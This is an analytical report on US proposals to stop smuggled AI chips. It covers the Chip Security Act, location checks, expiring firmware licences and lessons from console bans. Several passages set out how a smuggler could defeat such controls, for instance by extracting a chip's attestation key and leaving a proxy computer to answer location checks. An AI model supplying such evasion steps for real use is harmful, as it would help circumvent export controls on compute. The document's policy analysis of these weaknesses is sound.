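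The bill does not ban diverted chips. One clause provides that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that limits where a chip works, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The clause does not forbid these measures outright, and another clause preserves the government's other enforcement powers. But a Secretary who wanted to require kill switches would need authority from a different law.

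Chips in the United States are exempt, as are chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The requirement seems to cover chips already abroad only when they are re-exported or transferred within a country, so the law would do little about chips already smuggled abroad. The Secretary could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other conditions were met.

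The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the defence bill. Unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said his approval was the last one needed.

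The sources told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. By December 4 Congress had neither published nor passed the final package, so the law could still differ in detail from the June version. The package was likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Objections and the sponsors' reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had privately argued in 2025 that location checks would need entirely new technology, would be easy to fool and would create security holes, according to Freedom Bunker.

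Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's position. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. This is one side's memory of a private conversation, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. Eight months after the industry's letter, the company was requiring customers to install software that can verify location.

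That does not settle whether location checks can be fooled. Nvidia may have meant that no existing method could withstand an owner determined to cheat, which is much harder than helping an honest operator with an audit. Measuring signal delay addresses part of this objection, because an owner cannot make signals travel faster than light. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

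The security objection is strongest against kill switches. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that building kill switches or backdoors into chips "would be a gift to hackers", since anyone who stole the means of control could use it too. A location check creates less danger because it cannot stop a chip, but it requires a connection to an outside server, which a data centre might avoid for security reasons. The bill would let the Secretary accept inspections instead at such data centres.

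Opponents also fear losing customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and writes that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that buyers of AI chips will turn to China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

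The satellite case shows that export rules can help foreign competitors, but his figures are weak evidence about location checks, because Huawei shipped those chips inside China, where the US already restricts sales of Nvidia's best products. The bill's burden would fall on buyers in countries such as Malaysia, who want chips they are allowed to have. The bill could also help some of them, because it asks the Secretary to consider looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms.

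Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date could bring diverted chips back or hide unauthorised ones. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which are longer than in the 2025 version. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post "not deeply researched", but the point about inspections is sound. The bill's wording does not prevent surprise visits, so the Secretary could require them in the regulations.

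### Licences that expire

A location check can reveal that a chip has reached Shanghai, but it doesn't stop the chip from working there. An expiring licence is meant to do that. The licence would be a signed permission, stored on the chip, that names the chip and limits its use. Before reaching the limit, the owner would have to get a new licence from the issuer, which could be the maker or a government. The chip would check the signature and, without a valid licence, slow down or stop running. Microsoft planned a similar daily check for the Xbox One in 2013.

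The owner can renew the licence without connecting the chip to the internet, because a signed file can arrive by any route. Petrie described a version of this scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). The chip's maker could add the scheme through a firmware update if the chip already had signature checks on its firmware, protection against reverting to older versions, and secure memory for the licence records.

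Petrie thought, based on public documents, that Nvidia's H100 had all three and that existing chips might support the scheme within a year. Unless the hardware changed, an owner could still attack the chip physically, but he argued that this might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

A later design would make such an attack harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into each chip, with every block checking the licence independently. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to disable the others. Each block produces fresh random numbers so that nobody can reuse an old licence. The blocks need only standard circuit parts, but makers would have to build them into new chips and could not add them to chips already sold.

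Shorter licences stop diverted chips sooner, but they also mean that more chips stop if the issuer's system fails. If diversions happen at random times, a diverted chip will run for another 45 days on average with a 90-day licence, or about half a day with a daily one. A two-day failure of the issuer's system would stop every chip on a daily licence. It would stop only about 2% of those on 90-day licences if their expiry dates were spread evenly and every owner renewed at the last moment.

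A short licence is also useless if the issuer keeps renewing it. The issuer first has to learn about the diversion from a signal check, an inspection or an informant, and then decide whether the evidence is good enough to shut the chip down. An error would do much more harm than it would with location reports alone, because an honest operator's chips would stop in the middle of their work.

According to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose requiring licences to operate advanced chips, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If Congress passed the bill and required chips to stop without a licence, the law would conflict with Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switches.

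## What carries over from consoles to AI chips and what does not

Researchers who propose controls for AI chips have compared them with everyday products. CNAS (2024) points out that iPhones refuse to install unauthorised apps, that Google checks remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that many video games rely on a PC's TPM. These examples show that a device can prove its state to a server. They don't show what owners do once a server refuses their device, but the history of console bans does. The comparisons with console bans here are inferences from that history unless they are attributed to a named source.

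### Whether the holder needs the service

If a chip maker refused online service to a company that trains AI models in its own data centre, the company would lose even less than a console player who never goes online. That player gives up matches against strangers, which the console maker's servers arrange. The company's chips mainly exchange data with one another over its own network, so they can do all the work it bought them for without contacting the maker.

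The company still needs repairs, replacement parts and new software. Nvidia has begun to use its partner programme as leverage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This puts pressure on providers that want partner status, but not on a company that bought its chips from a smuggler and could never have become a partner.

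Console makers gained more power over owners as consoles came to depend more on online services. A banned Xbox 360 could still play almost any new disc, but a banned Switch 2 cannot run games sold on game-key cards. An AI chip with an expiring licence would depend on the licence's issuer for all its work, so refusing to renew the licence would have more force than a console ban.

### Copied identities and duplicates

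Owners of banned Xbox 360s got back online by copying the key vault of an unbanned console. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same weakness in AI chips, where anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location.

In 2025 researchers published attacks that used physical access to servers to extract attestation keys from their processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a forum post in defence of secure hardware, argues that the attacks reflect low demand for strong protection rather than a limit of the technology. Intel's SGX, for example, once protected against replayed memory contents, but Intel removed this protection because it slowed the processor down. Stronger protection may be possible, as the post argues, but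 data centres have to rely on the chips they can buy.

A server can notice a copied identity more easily with AI chips than with consoles. Players who share a copied Switch card may never be online at the same time. But a data-centre chip normally runs around the clock and can report every day, so an original and its copy would soon report at the same time from different places.

This helps only if the original chip keeps reporting. Suppose a trader owns a chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia. He extracts its key, ships the chip to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the checks with that key. The server running the checks receives answers from only one device with that identity, in the right place, because the chip in Shanghai never connects. Measuring signal delay doesn't expose him either, since the computer that answers is in Malaysia. An inspector who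 opened the machine that was supposed to hold the chip would find it missing.

The trader would have to repeat this for every chip he moved, because each has its own key. If each chip took a technician a day, the method would be practical for 50 chips but very slow for 10,000. The danger would be much greater if one secret worked for many devices, as Sony's signing key did on the PlayStation 3.

### What silence means

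When a Switch stops connecting, Nintendo can't tell whether the owner has stopped using it or started playing copied games offline. Nobody has promised Nintendo that the console will keep connecting.

The operator of an AI data centre can make such a promise, and a missing report is then grounds for suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation, so nobody would have to prove what the party was hiding. The paper is about states, but a sales contract could apply the same rule to a neocloud.

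The seller would still have to work out why a chip had stopped reporting. Suppose that on any day 1% of an operator's 10,000 chips fail to report because of faults, repairs or network trouble. The theft of 20 chips would hardly change the daily total of about 100 silent chips. The seller could find the stolen ones by checking how long each chip had been silent, since they wouldn't start reporting again as repaired chips do. If 5,000 chips fell silent on the same day, the seller would have good reason to send an inspector, though the cause might be a power cut.

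Chips that never joined the monitoring service are harder to deal with, because they never sent reports whose absence would be noticed. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording where every chip is at the start, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping each one under observation. Nintendo could not have done this for consoles in millions of living rooms. A chip maker sells to far fewer sites, but it would also have to follow the chips through traders and server builders.

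With an expiring licence, the chip stops if the owner doesn't renew, whatever the reason. The issuer no longer has to guess the reason for an owner's silence, but an honest owner loses the use of the chip even when the reason is innocent.

### The attacker's resources

The parallel is weakest when it comes to the attackers' resources. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist attacks by ordinary players, not by a laboratory with unlimited money. AI chip smugglers can afford a laboratory, and a government might let them use one of its own.

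Suppose a diverted chip is worth $30,000 to its holder, a figure made up for this example. An attack that costs $5 million to develop and $500 per chip to carry out would cost $10 million for 10,000 chips, or $1,000 each, about 3% of a chip's value. Even without the development cost, the same attack on a console would cost more than the console.

People who propose chip controls generally admit that the hardware isn't ready for such an opponent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical attack, potentially by states, as an open problem. Baker and colleagues, who include the RAND researcher Lennart Heim, write that security features inside a chip would give inspectors the clearest view of what it does, but that these features pose unsolved technical problems and may depend on suppliers that one side distrusts. Insecure chips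 may also need replacing. They expect that states could get around the technical checks until research has advanced substantially.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure around the AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's work. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The circuit would have no remote trigger, so nobody could use it to destroy chips from a distance. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

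Chip sellers can send inspectors to look for violations. Nvidia already sends people to data centres, whereas Nintendo could not visit homes to look for flash cartridges. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work as further sources of evidence. Moving 10,000 chips takes many people, any of whom might talk, whereas a player can modify a console alone.

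### The cost of refusing an honest user

When Nintendo bans a console by mistake, one household loses online play, but mistakenly banning an AI chip can also stop the chips around it from working.

Suppose an honest operator has 10,000 chips and the licence system wrongly rejects 0.1% of them at each renewal, so ten chips stop. If each chip was doing separate work, the operator loses 0.1% of its computing power until somebody corrects the error. But if all 10,000 were working on one training job that cannot continue without those ten, the other 9,990 sit idle too, and an hour's stop wastes 10,000 chip-hours instead of 10.

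A 0.1% error rate would therefore be far too high for such a job. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 chips pass is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of getting through a renewal with no wrongful refusal, the operator would need an error rate of about one in a million per chip.

More frequent renewals cause more wrongful refusals. At the same 0.1% rate, the operator would have about 40 a year with a 90-day licence and about 3,650 with a daily one.

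The operator can limit the damage by keeping spare chips, saving the job's progress regularly and renewing well before the deadline. If it asks for a new licence 30 days early, the issuer's support desk has a month to correct a wrongful refusal before any chip stops. Nintendo gave console owners no such warning, although Sony gave one to PlayStation 3 owners in 2011. A chip seller also has fewer and larger customers than a console maker, so it can telephone an operator and check the serial numbers before refusing a licence.

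Early renewal also helps smugglers a little. If every owner renews when 30 days remain, a chip diverted at a random moment has between 30 and 90 days left on its licence. The average is 60 days, compared with 45 if owners renew only at expiry.

### An example with 10,000 diverted chips

Suppose a trader diverts 10,000 chips to a private data centre in a country that is barred from buying them. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, so 10,000 would be about 7% of that year's total. The holder trains its own models and doesn't rent the chips out. The seller has found out about the diversion and can respond in three ways.

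| Response | What the holder loses | Chips at full speed after 90 days | What one copied identity changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse vendor services | Repairs, replacements and new software | Nearly all | It might obtain software for all 10,000 |
| Admit only attested chips to a cloud | Access to that cloud and to models released only to attested chips | Nearly all | It might admit one machine and expose any model sent to it |
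| Stop renewing a 90-day licence | All computing, or full speed | None | Little, unless the holder can put the identity into the other chips |

Refusing vendor services works slowly. If 5% of the holder's 10,000 chips failed each year and none could be replaced, about 8,570 would still work after three years. The holder could also take parts from broken servers or buy more chips from the trader. With a single copied identity, the holder could regain much of the lost software if the seller checks the identity only when someone downloads an update and the same file works on every chip.

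The cloud's refusal barely affects this holder, because it never wanted to join. It would matter to a trader who planned to rent the chips out, or to a company that wanted to run somebody else's encrypted model. In the second case, one copied identity could do serious harm. A machine that uses an extracted attestation key to pose as a secure chip could receive the key to the model, and the holder could then decrypt the model and copy it to all 10,000 chips. By comparison, a console maker that let one copied console online gained only one unwanted player.

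Only the licence can stop chips that otherwise need nothing from outside. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, about 111 chips stop working each day once the seller stops renewing licences, until none is left running. But the seller first has to learn of the diversion. If that takes 30 days and the seller renews licences in the meantime, the chips run for an average of 75 days after the diversion instead of 45.

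Copying one chip's identity gains the holder little, because each licence is valid for only one chip. A holder with 10,000 chips could obtain a valid licence for the chip whose identity it copied, but the other 9,999 would reject it. If the design lets the holder replace a chip's identity, however, as Xbox 360 owners could replace a key vault, all 10,000 chips could use the same identity and run on one licence, while the issuer saw a single chip renewing on time. The identity that the licence check reads therefore has to be fixed in the circuits. A holder who could disable the check would need neither a licence nor a copied identity.

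### Arguments over expiring licences

Fines and lost partner status deter companies that fear them. The main argument for licences is that automatic enforcement could also work, as Petrie and colleagues argue, against terrorists who don't care about punishment or powerful states that can resist it. Their design includes something close to a 90-day licence. A chip's guarantee processor would have to install a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, or it would block the chip from operating. Whoever controlled the rules could shorten the interval in a crisis and lengthen it afterwards.

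Licences could also make exports easier. A government that could stop misused chips from working would have less reason to ban sales to a whole country. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for reliable checks on how buyers use their chips. They think such checks could increase American companies' revenue while still meeting the security aims of the bans.

The main objection is that whoever issues the licences might abuse that power. An issuer could refuse renewal during a trade dispute, demand a higher price or punish a customer for its politics. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company adds that hospitals use its chips in scanners and air-traffic systems use them for radar. Most proposals concern data-centre chips, so the danger would be narrower than these examples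 suggest, although a hospital may depend on a data centre too.

Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993 that let officials read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found flaws in it, and people distrusted it because officials had access. The comparison is only partly fair, because a licence check can work without reading any of the owner's data, and its rules can be public. But Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure applies to both. Someone who stole the licence issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attack that disabled the issuer's servers could stop legally owned chips from working.

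According to *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips because of an export violation. The effect of doing so on buyers' trust therefore appears untested. Among console makers, Nintendo is not known to have used the power it reserved to disable a Switch 2, but Microsoft seems to have switched off some offline functions of banned consoles in 2009.

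Several issuers could share the power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement, and Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states set the rules, on hardware whose design anyone could inspect. An issuer enforces a licence by withholding its signature, so the number of signatures required determines how many issuers must refuse to stop the chips. If a licence needed signatures from all five issuers in a group, any one of them could stop the chips, but if any three signatures were enough, at least three issuers would have to refuse.

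The same arrangement protects against outages. If each of the five issuers' systems is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, renewal is impossible about 4.9% of the time when all five have to sign, but only about 0.001% of the time when three are enough. This works only if the issuers are separate. Five American agencies would probably go along with the same government decision, so a foreign buyer would have good reason to treat them as one.

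An outage can also last for weeks, as the PlayStation Network's did in 2011. If a licence issuer failed for three weeks, about 23% of chips on 90-day licences would stop, assuming expiry dates were evenly spread and owners renewed at the last moment. None would stop if every owner renewed 30 days before expiry.

### How buyers react to remote control

China's government objected to remote control of chips before any law required it. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator claimed unnamed American experts had said Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

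The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' call for tracking features, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act had been introduced in May and had not advanced since, so a proposal was enough to give Beijing a reason, or an excuse, to question the chips. The claim about existing technology may have come from research papers, since CNAS had argued in 2024 that leading chips already contained much of what its proposed controls would need. That would be evidence that someone could build such controls, but not that Nvidia had built them.

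It is hard to tell how many sales this fear has prevented. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales* reports that by October 2025 China had barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's latest chips, and mentions the trade war as the background. Beijing was also reportedly reluctant to buy the H200 in 2026, which The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) links to the progress of China's own chip industry. But Chinese buyers had not abandoned American chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026.

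Buyers of AI chips do have an increasingly good alternative to American ones. Huawei expects to have its next AI chip by early 2027, about nine months ahead of schedule, according to The Korea Times, although training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering. Console buyers who disliked Microsoft's planned daily check could choose a PlayStation 4 instead. A buyer of AI chips may have to rewrite software to switch makers, which gives an American issuer more room to impose conditions, though less as rival chips improve.

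A location check should worry buyers less than a licence, because it cannot shut down a chip. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think chipmakers can build one without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. China's regulator nevertheless questioned Nvidia about tracking and shutdown together. Sharma's column, in an Indian newspaper, also treats monitoring data as the first step towards a kill switch. Engineers can separate tracking from shutdown, but a foreign government may not believe they will stay separate.

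### Who is renting the chips

Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). An investor told AFP that chips there can be "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

Attestation cannot identify this customer, because a chip's firmware and settings are the same whether the operator rents it to a Malaysian university or a Chinese company. A more detailed check could also record the customer's program, but two customers can run the same program. Recording the program would also raise privacy concerns, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that checks must not leak owners' trade secrets. A location check cannot identify the customer either, because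 it locates only the chip.

Console networks checked the device and the user separately. A cloud provider likewise needs to identify both its chips and its customer. The customer's name may still not reveal who is using the chips, because a company in Singapore can rent them and pass the access on, much as a banned player can open another account under a different name. The provider has to find out who owns the customer by checking company records and asking questions.

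American lawmakers also address diverted chips and rented chips in separate bills. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Chip Security Act deals with chips that buyers divert after a legal sale, while the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over rentals. The Korea Times reports that the department also issued its own rule on rentals in November 2026, which requires overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify the end users.

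Nvidia set its own limit on rentals earlier that month. It told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. If an operator with 10,000 H100s measured its business in chips, it could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still comply, and all 4,900 would pass attestation. The government's rule would require a licence at about 750 chips, less than a sixth of that number.
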